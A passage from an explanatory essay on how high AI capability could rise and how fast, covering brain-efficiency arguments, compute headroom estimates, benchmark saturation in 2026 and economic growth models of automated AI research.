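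Hartmann also argues that a single constraint is enough to end exponential growth. That's true, but the constraint could take effect at any level. The bacteria in his example stop multiplying when they reach the edge of their dish, so their final number depends on its size. He said that his point about algorithms was his weakest. He put the brain's power use at 12 watts, so he accepted that there must be huge efficiency gains somewhere.

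Stiefel and Coggan argued in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* that present chips are a significant and perhaps insurmountable barrier to superintelligence because they use so much more energy than brains. In Ord's terms, this is a limit of the hardware paradigm, and the brain shows that a more efficient kind of hardware can exist.

### Room above the brain

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think brains are far below what physics allows. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare neurons with transistors. Even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times a second, while a transistor can switch billions of times a second, making it at least ten million times faster. If reproducing the effect of one nerve pulse took a thousand transistor steps in a row, a digital mind could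 still think 10,000 times faster than a person and get through a year of human thought in 53 minutes.

Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate covers how a pulse passes on information, but not how a neuron decides whether to fire. They would be surprised if that decision needed many more than a thousand steps in a row, though they know of no scientific consensus on how many transistors it would take. Real systems also lose time moving data. The fastest language model speed mentioned earlier, 2,500 tokens a second, is about 750 times as fast as a person speaks, but producing a token isn't the same as having a thought. The figure of 10,000 is therefore best read as they present it, as a rough indication of what existing transistors allow.

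Jake Cannell sees much less room for improvement. In *Brain Efficiency* he estimates that the brain's wiring, given its layout, uses no more than about ten times the minimum energy needed for reliable signals. The forum post *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* lists his wider claim that the brain is close to the best practical computer that runs on 10 watts. If so, a machine as capable as the brain and running on the same 10 watts could be made faster only by giving up something else, such as compactness.

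But a brain can send signals efficiently and still send many that it doesn't need. A badly written program wastes most of its work even on a perfect chip, and engineers can often remove a large part of an artificial neural network without changing its behaviour much. Cannell's figures are therefore weak evidence of how much thinking the best possible design could get from the same signals. They also apply only to a fixed amount of power. A 100-megawatt data centre has ten million times as much power as his 10-watt computer, so larger machines could do more than a brain even if the brain wasted nothing.

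Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to plateau at or near human intelligence, at least if groups of AI systems are counted as well as single ones. AI systems can take in information faster than people can, hold more of it in working memory, move to better hardware, make perfect copies of themselves and pool what the copies learn. These advantages grow with computing power, and people cannot match them by adding brain tissue.

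Including groups makes this conclusion much easier to defend. A thousand copies of an AI as good as one engineer would get more done than any single engineer. But they might all fail at the same problem, because copies tend to make the same mistakes. Genewein and colleagues' argument is therefore stronger for the amount of work AI could do than for the depth of its best ideas.

Their standard for superintelligence is higher than the performance of a thousand engineers. Such a system would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who worked on one problem for ten years using 2010 technology, and finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. They insist that it would still be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. It would have to discover facts using instruments of limited precision. Building anything would take time, energy and materials, and some arrangements of matter may be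 impossible to make.

### Thinking faster and thinking better

A mind could be much faster than a person without being any better at thinking. Walsh cites the writer Vernor Vinge, who observed that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Hutter similarly notes that people are more intelligent than dogs but not faster.

He then considers how extra speed would affect a mind that interacts with its surroundings. If the mind and its surroundings speed up equally, the mind notices no difference. If only the mind speeds up, it has more time to think between observations. Its decisions should improve, but it also receives less information for each hour of its own thinking, and at some point further thought about the same facts may stop helping. For a scientist who thought 10,000 times faster than normal, a one-day experiment would feel like it took 27 years.

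Speed can still improve decisions. A chess program finds stronger moves when it has longer to search. Yampolskiy adds that most intelligence tests have time limits, so a faster mind would score higher, and that a 1980s computer chip could have recognized live speech if it had run faster. But many learning programs level off below the best possible performance however long they run. Hutter concludes that it is hard to separate speed clearly from intelligence. The distinction matters for ceilings because Hartmann's limit concerns what a mind can understand. An AI at that limit could still be thousands of times faster than a person and exist in millions of copies.

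The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall tried to separate the two by dividing intelligence by the number of operations per second. In *Intelligence and the Chinese Room*, an essay on the Foresight Institute's website, he argues that this ratio must have an upper bound. He starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which someone who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following written rules. Hall's version goes as follows:

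1. A person carries out an AI program by hand, with cards and files, at perhaps a quadrillionth of the speed of a computer.
2. The program keeps rewriting itself so that it needs fewer steps to achieve the same results.
3. If it could do this without limit, the person with the cards would eventually answer as fast as the computer used to, or even faster.
4. That is clearly impossible, so the intelligence that a program can get from each operation has a maximum.

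The argument is convincing for any fixed task, because no program can answer a question in fewer steps than it takes to read the relevant parts of it. However, the resulting bound is very loose. At a quadrillionth of normal speed, the person needs 32 million years to reproduce one second of the program's thinking. Even if the program became a trillion times more efficient, the person would still need 17 minutes, so the impossible result would not follow. Hall's bound also applies to each operation, so a machine could exceed any given level of intelligence by doing more operations, unless something else stopped it.

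### Adding up the headroom

Forethought tried to estimate how much further AI could improve before reaching these ceilings, measured in effective compute. The estimate leaves out human obstacles such as regulation, and Forethought calls it a rough research note.

| Source of progress | Room, in factors of ten | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 12 (range 9–15) | 12 |
| Chip technology, up to Landauer's limit | about 6 | 18 |
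| Chip production, with solar power on Earth | about 5 | 23 |
| Chip production, with all the Sun's energy | about 9 more | 32 |

The software figure, which is the least certain, comes from comparing AI training with human learning:

1. A person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in a lifetime of learning.
2. GPT-6, which didn't exist when Forethought wrote in March 2025, would take 10²⁹ operations to train if the jump from GPT-4 was as large as the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4.
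3. If the operations in GPT-6 were as useful as those in a brain, its training would be 10⁵ times less efficient than human learning. That leaves room for at least five factors of ten.
4. People could also learn far more efficiently than they do. They spend little of their lives in focused study, often with poor material, and evolution had to work within biological constraints. A separate estimate by Davidson and Houlden puts this at another 4 to 10 factors.
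5. The total is 9 to 15 factors, with a midpoint of 12.

An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At the low end of Forethought's range of factors, one such chip could match the whole GPT-6 training run in 28 hours. At the midpoint it would need 100 seconds, and at the high end a tenth of a second. Even the low end would be astonishing, and the high end is hard to believe because in that time the chip could read only about 0.3 terabytes from its memory, a small fraction of the text that developers now use for training.

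The fourth step is the weakest assumption because it rests on judgement rather than measurement. The second step is a guess about one model, and if the real training run took 10²⁷ operations, the gap in the third step would shrink from five factors to three. The comparison also ignores evolution. A baby's brain starts with a structure that took hundreds of millions of years to develop, and Hartmann suggested that this might explain much of the brain's apparent efficiency. The human genome contains only about 6 billion bits, so it can't hold much factual knowledge. But finding even a short set of instructions can take an enormous search, and Forethought doesn't include that search in what human learning requires.

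The figure for chip technology is the gap to Landauer's limit described earlier. Conventional chip technology can provide only about two of that gap's six factors, and the others need hardware that nobody knows how to build.

For chip production, Forethought estimated that AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity and that this share could rise a hundredfold. It also estimated that solar power on Earth could increase the energy available to the economy by a factor of about 3,000, for a combined factor of 300,000. If the factor of 3,000 applies to all the energy people now use, reaching it would take about a third of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. An economy could stop well short of that for reasons that have little to do with physics, such as needing the land for other uses.

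Even if the totals are right, they don't show how much more intelligent a system could become. Forethought estimates that the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took about four factors of ten in physical compute, and more in effective compute because algorithms also improved. If each factor of ten always brought the same gain in capability, 12 factors would amount to fewer than three such jumps, and 23 to fewer than six. That may or may not be enough for a system far beyond any person, since nobody knows how many jumps separate GPT-4 from the best human thinking.

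A ceiling far above present AI may still be close in time. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. At that pace, AI developers would close a gap of 23 factors of ten in 23 years.

### What the results of 2026 show

If AI were already close to a ceiling, its progress should be slowing down. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, is one way to check. The method behind it gives each AI system a capability C, and gives each test a difficulty D and a slope s. It assumes that a system's score on a test will be

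1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

and finds the values that best fit all the published scores. Systems that took both an easy test and a hard one connect the two, so the scale can continue after the easy test has stopped being useful.

According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index rose from 125.8 in March 2023 (GPT-4) to 142.3 in December 2024 (OpenAI's o1), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). It estimates the recent trend at about 14 points a year. Hartmann had expected progress to start levelling off quite soon as AI approached the limits of human knowledge, but the index shows no sign of that so far.

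Progress on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's collection of research-level mathematics problems, was even faster. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best system solved about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the test saturated.

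Scores on a test level off near 100%, even if capability keeps rising. On a test with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, the formula above gives a score of 50% for a system with a capability of 140, 88% at 150, 98% at 160 and 99.8% at 170. The last ten points of capability raise the score by less than two percentage points. A system at 200 would be almost impossible to distinguish from one at 170 by its score.

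Mistakes in a test can lower its ceiling further. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems. Wherever the official answer was wrong, a correct solution counted as a failure, so a perfect mathematician would have scored below 100%. Tests with known answers also have a more basic limit, because someone had to solve the problems first. A full score shows that a system can do what the people who wrote the test could do, but not how much more it could do.

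Unsolved problems avoid this difficulty. Genewein and colleagues list several recent results that AI systems produced without an answer to copy. These results include the two candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, OpenAI's proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts written in a single batch. If even some of these hold up, an AI can add to human knowledge by reasoning alone, at least in mathematics, where a proof needs no experiment.

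These results are still consistent with Hartmann's ceiling, because a brilliant person who knew all of mathematics might have found the same proofs. Mathematicians also simplified the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis soon after it appeared. The results don't test his claim about subjects such as biology, where new knowledge depends on experiments. But they make his ceiling look higher, since a mind at that level could apparently settle questions that specialists had left open for decades.

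Steady gains can't show that the ceiling is far away either. Suppose some measure of AI grows exponentially at first and then levels off along an ordinary S-shaped curve. At a twentieth of its ceiling, it's only 5% below the exponential trend, and most measurements of AI are too imprecise to detect such a small difference. If the measure doubled every year at the start, it would go from a twentieth of the ceiling to half of it in just over four years. A sudden obstacle, such as a shortage of some material, might give no warning at all.

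A slowdown would also be ambiguous, because companies might have spent less or reached the limits of one design. Better evidence for a ceiling would be a task where results stopped improving while harder problems remained and computing power, data and algorithms kept getting better. Researchers would still have to try very different designs before concluding that the task itself set the limit. They didn't need to do this for checkers, because Schaeffer and his colleagues proved what the best possible result was. Nobody has a comparable proof for science, engineering or politics.

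## What ceilings do to the speed of AI progress

Researchers can study how fast AI might approach its ceilings without knowing where they are. The speed depends largely on recursive improvement, in which AI systems do part of the research that produces better AI systems. Good's intelligence explosion is the extreme case. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. The paper concentrates on software, because a company can use an improved model almost at once, whereas better chips depend on years of manufacturing and construction.

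### The growth equation

Many models of recursive improvement start from one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is a measure of AI capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent r describes how strongly present capability speeds up further progress. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed, and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, doubling A less than doubles the speed, so A keeps rising but its percentage growth rate falls. If r is above 1, the percentage growth rate keeps increasing and A reaches infinity in a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity.

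Suppose A starts at 1 and initially grows at 10% a year:

| Year | r = ½ | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | infinite |
| 20 | 4.0 | 7.4 | – |

Hardly anyone expects a real capability to become infinite. A level limit makes each of these curves S-shaped. The simplest way to include one is to multiply the right-hand side of the equation by (1 − A/K), where K is the ceiling. This factor is close to 1 while A is far below K, so the early part of the curve barely changes, and it falls to zero as A approaches K.

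With a ceiling of 1,000, A reaches 500 after about 540 years if r is ½, 69 years if r is 1, and 10 years if r is 2. When r is 2, A takes nine years to reach 10, one more year to reach 500, and then about three weeks to reach 990.

Whether r exceeds 1 depends on two opposing effects. More efficient AI lets a company run more automated researchers on the same chips, but researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first. Economists often write this as

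dA/dt = c × L^λ × A^(1−β)

where L is the amount of research labour and c is a constant. The number λ measures how much extra labour speeds up progress, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises. If AI does all the research and L grows in proportion to A, then r = 1 + λ − β. Growth therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β, or in other words if the ratio λ/β is above 1. Economists call this ratio the returns to research effort.

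Ord points out that A in such models often stands for efficiency, so they describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour and leave out gains in its intelligence. He also shows that the singularity depends on the exact form of the equation. If dA/dt equals A × log A, A eventually outgrows every exponential but stays finite at every date. This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as their number grew.

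### Generation time

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI improves in steps, because developers have to design, train and test a new system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of one such round the generation time. If round n takes a time Tₙ and adds ΔAₙ to capability, he proves that capability reaches infinity by a finite date if and only if

- the sum of all the times Tₙ is finite, and
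- the sum of all the gains ΔAₙ is infinite.

If the times the rounds take add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If the gains add up to a finite total, even infinitely many rounds cannot raise capability by more than that total.

Far exceeding one condition does not make up for failing the other, while barely meeting both is enough, as two of Ord's examples show. In the first, round n takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2 to the power A. Starting from 1, A has 620 digits after four rounds, but the total time grows without limit as rounds are added, so A is finite at every date. In the second, round n takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 of a year, and adds only 1/n to A. After more than nine years and 12,000 rounds, A has risen by only 10, yet it reaches infinity after about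 101 years.

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a simpler case in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed after two years, and AI researchers running on those computers do all the work of improving them. The next doubling then takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. The doubling times add up to 48 months (24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + …), so computer speed in the model becomes infinite after four years.

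Now suppose no doubling can take less than a month. The first five take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, so capability is 32 times its starting value after 46.5 months. The next would have taken about three weeks, but with the floor, it and every later doubling take a month. At month 48, when the model without a floor reaches infinity, this one has reached only 64 times its starting value. Its growth is now steadily exponential but still very fast, and a year after the floor takes effect, capability is 131,000 times its starting value.

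Even if each generation of AI takes some minimum time to develop, one generation could bring several doublings in capability, so doubling time would not necessarily have a minimum. If each generation brought a larger percentage gain than the last, capability could still grow faster than any exponential. But it could not reach infinity by a finite date, because only finitely many generations would fit before then.

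Ord thinks such a floor is particularly likely. A round can take decades for a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips, months for a better way of training a model, or seconds for a change to the software around a model. The shortest rounds affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so he expects their gains to run out quickly unless the slower parts improve too. If each round brought the same percentage gain, AI would first improve exponentially at the pace of human research, then accelerate as automation shortened the rounds. It would then settle into a faster exponential at machine speed and finally level off at a ceiling.

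### Dividing the research

Automation could provide the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if AI systems reached expert level without needing more compute to run than today's. This figure follows from Chan and colleagues' estimates that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day and that AI uses around 500,000 tokens to do what a human researcher does in a day.

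Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, doubts that progress could make use of so many researchers. Doubling a factory's inputs at least doubles its output, because the factory can repeat the same production process, but describing the same algorithm twice is worth no more than describing it once. Standard growth models allow for some duplication, but they still assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are.

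Trammell, who heads economics research at Epoch AI, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. With an accurate simulator of the production line, they could test many changes at once, and a larger team would then be useful. He calls such tools and methods parallelization technology, and proposes that

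effective research = the smaller of (research effort available) and (research effort that people can divide, coordinate and merge)

Suppose a company starts with as many automated researchers as it can coordinate. If the number it has then grows tenfold a year while the number it can coordinate grows threefold a year, after three years it will have 1,000 times as many researchers but be able to coordinate only 27 times as many.

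Trammell distinguishes three cases, assuming that returns to research are high enough for an explosion in the standard model:

- **Coordination keeps up with research effort.** The explosion happens as the standard model predicts.
- **Coordination improves more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology itself.** The explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
- **Coordination improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth.** Automation may permanently raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

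None of these cases has a fixed ceiling on capability, because better tools keep raising the amount of research that people can divide up. Automation may also bring one large jump in that amount, since new copies of a model don't need years of education. AI could also speed up research by better judging which experiments are worth running. More varied copies would help too. Trammell suggests that an Einstein and a Bohr might have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins.

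To measure the effect, he proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model called NanoGPT cheaper to train, for the same length of time. Researchers could then see at what size extra agents mostly duplicate work, and how far better coordination tools raise that size. The fixed period matters because progress over many months also slows as ideas get harder to find. The agent-team experiments described earlier found that the best team size depends on the method, but they used other tasks, often with small budgets, so they don't show how fast coordination in AI research can improve.

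### Scarce compute for experiments

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If a company had a million automated researchers but no more chips than before, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting to run experiments. Whether this shortage would stop a software-only explosion depends largely on how well research labour can replace experimental compute.

Economists measure how easily labour can replace compute by the elasticity of substitution. If it is zero, more of one is useless without more of the other. If it is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it in 2025 using two models and a decade of data on four AI companies. One model gave an estimate of about 2.6, while the other, which assumed that useful experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, gave an estimate of about zero.

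These estimates imply very different growth in research output. Suppose labour and compute matter equally at the start, and labour then rises a thousandfold while compute stays the same. With an elasticity of 2.6, research output rises about 330-fold. With an elasticity of ½ it can never more than double, and with zero it doesn't rise at all.

Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. They write that if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that a software-only explosion is impossible. Better algorithms alone would not solve the problem, because they make training and experiments more efficient by the same proportion. But they also see reasons to doubt that experiments must grow this way. Developers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones, and further research might improve those predictions.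 However, some ideas work well only at a large scale, so developers could miss them in small tests.

AI researchers disagree too. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Some researchers thought engineers could overcome a compute shortage by building more, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth. Those at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. This split is hard to interpret because company researchers see the newest systems first but also have commercial reasons for optimism. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the numbers are a poor guide to opinion in the field.

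A compute bottleneck would mainly limit the speed of AI progress. Progress could continue as companies built more chips, but only as fast as new factories and power stations allowed.

### Efficiency against capability

A million weak researchers may not be able to replace a single excellent one, however many chips they have. But the standard growth equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could outperform Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds this implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of computing power on those tasks.

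In Tadepalli's model, a self-sustaining acceleration with fixed chips and staff requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the overall speed. Suppose AI can do 95% of the tasks and has unlimited computing power. If extra work on one task can't make up for too little work on another, research can speed up at most 20-fold, as in Amdahl's law. With the moderate substitution between tasks that Tadepalli assumes, the limit rises to about 2,200-fold. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more and more tasks.

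Tadepalli expresses both conditions as returns, which must exceed 1. AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while research staff at leading companies grows about 2.4-fold. For efficiency, dividing the logarithms of the more exact growth factors gives returns of 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. Each doubling of cumulative research effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to keep progress from slowing.

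Tadepalli measures capability by the time horizon that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports. This is the length of task that an AI completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to better software. If research tasks vary in length the way METR's test tasks do, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The resulting estimate of the returns to capability is 3.45, well above the threshold.

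Both figures are very uncertain, with 95% ranges of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion. The result that efficiency is the tighter constraint is more robust, and held in 80% of cases.

The biggest unknown is how fast efficiency improves. The estimates that Tadepalli combines range from 9% a year to more than threefold a year. The lowest comes from a study of progress between 2012 and 2023, which found a total gain of 6,930-fold. Improvements that depend on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and improvements that help equally at any size contributed a factor of only about 2.6. This is a reason to doubt that small experiments can replace large ones, but Tadepalli's model can't be used to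 estimate how much that matters, because it leaves out the compute that experiments need.

It also assumes that some tasks always remain for people, and treats an AI with better judgement than any human researcher as merely more efficient. Judgement may be hard to automate. In 15 of Field and colleagues' interviews, researchers distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, by the economist Benjamin Jones, similarly finds that AI's effect on any field of research depends on the share of tasks it does, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

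### Evidence of acceleration

Researchers have also estimated the returns to research effort in several areas of computing. If the returns are above 1, progress would accelerate once AI did all the research, provided nothing else limited it.

| Based on | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| AI efficiency at fixed tasks (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision, one estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
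| Computer vision, another estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models lies entirely above it. Chan and colleagues warn that the estimates could be too high, because they come from a period when computing power was growing quickly, and some of the gains credited to better software may have depended on that growth. The estimates could also be too low, since most leave out improvements made after a model's initial training.

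Chan and colleagues calculate what would happen if the returns stayed at the average of three such estimates:

1. The average values are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the last.
2. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent pace of improvement in training efficiency from software alone.
3. Progress is ten times as fast after eight or nine doublings.
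4. Nine doublings take about 17 months in total.

A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Taken literally, the same numbers imply infinitely fast progress after about 19 months, so they cannot hold for long. The ninth doubling would take about two weeks, but large training runs can take three months or more. If every doubling needed a three-month run, progress could never be more than 1.5 times as fast as at the start. Developers might avoid this limit by improving the same model repeatedly without retraining it from scratch, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far that can go.

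The paper nonetheless concludes that the evidence, though preliminary and partly indirect, is consistent with a radical acceleration. It accepts that AI has not yet raised research productivity enough to start an explosion, but says the gains from newer systems are probably approaching that point. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

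AI companies' own figures show rapid automation. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80% of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. From March to August 2026, the share of the company's research and development that AI did on its own, with only broad human oversight, grew from 1% to 26%. But GPT-6 still failed some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

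The share of research work that AI automates does not directly measure how much faster research goes. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because people have to check what it produces. People's impressions of the speed-up are also unreliable. In a METR trial in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them faster. AI has improved greatly since then, so the trial is weak evidence about present productivity, but it shows why companies need to measure the effect directly.

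### The same ceiling at different speeds

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models a research system with a fixed ceiling and varies only how strongly better AI speeds up further research. Whether improvements build on one another depends on a ratio:

R = χa/σ

Here a is the boost that better AI could give to research, χ is the share of that boost that survives testing and reaches the next system, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. A small extra improvement leads to larger ones in later rounds if R is above 1, and its effect fades if R is below 1. As AI approaches the ceiling, σ grows without limit, so R falls below 1 and the acceleration ends.

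The length of a development cycle also caps the acceleration. A small lead can grow at most R-fold per cycle, however much money a company spends. If R is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the lead can at most double every six months.

Burtsev sets human-level AI at 50% of the ceiling and superintelligence at 80%, and assumes a cycle of six months:

| Strength of feedback (a) | Years to human-level AI | Further years to superintelligence |
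|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The ceiling is the same in every row, but the time from human-level AI to superintelligence ranges from 72 years to less than six months. These figures are not forecasts, because Burtsev chose the 24 years to fit expert surveys and nobody has measured the strength of the feedback. A new research approach could also raise the ceiling and start another acceleration.

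The doubling example shows how a rate limit compares with a level limit. The first doubling again takes 24 months and each later one half as long as the last, until they reach the shortest possible time:

| Shortest possible doubling | Time to reach 1,000 times | Time to reach a million times |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months (no speed-up) | 20 years | 40 years |
| 12 months | 11 years | 21 years |
| 6 months | 7 years | 12 years |
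| 1 month | 4.3 years | 5.1 years |
| No minimum | just under 4 years | just under 4 years |

If doublings can take as little as a month, a system reaches a ceiling a million times above its starting point in about five years. Progress can therefore be very fast even if the ceiling is very distant, and the ceiling does little to slow it until the system gets close. Forethought's rough estimate of 23 orders of magnitude in effective compute would leave room for such a rise.

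The rate limit makes a difference much sooner than the ceiling does. After five years, capability has grown 16-fold if doublings take at least a year, 64-fold if they take at least six months, and about 260,000-fold if they take at least one month. None of these systems would have reached a ceiling at a million times the starting level. Knowing how short development cycles can become is therefore more useful for forecasting the next few years than knowing where the ceiling is. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for initial training and for the reinforcement learning that follows.
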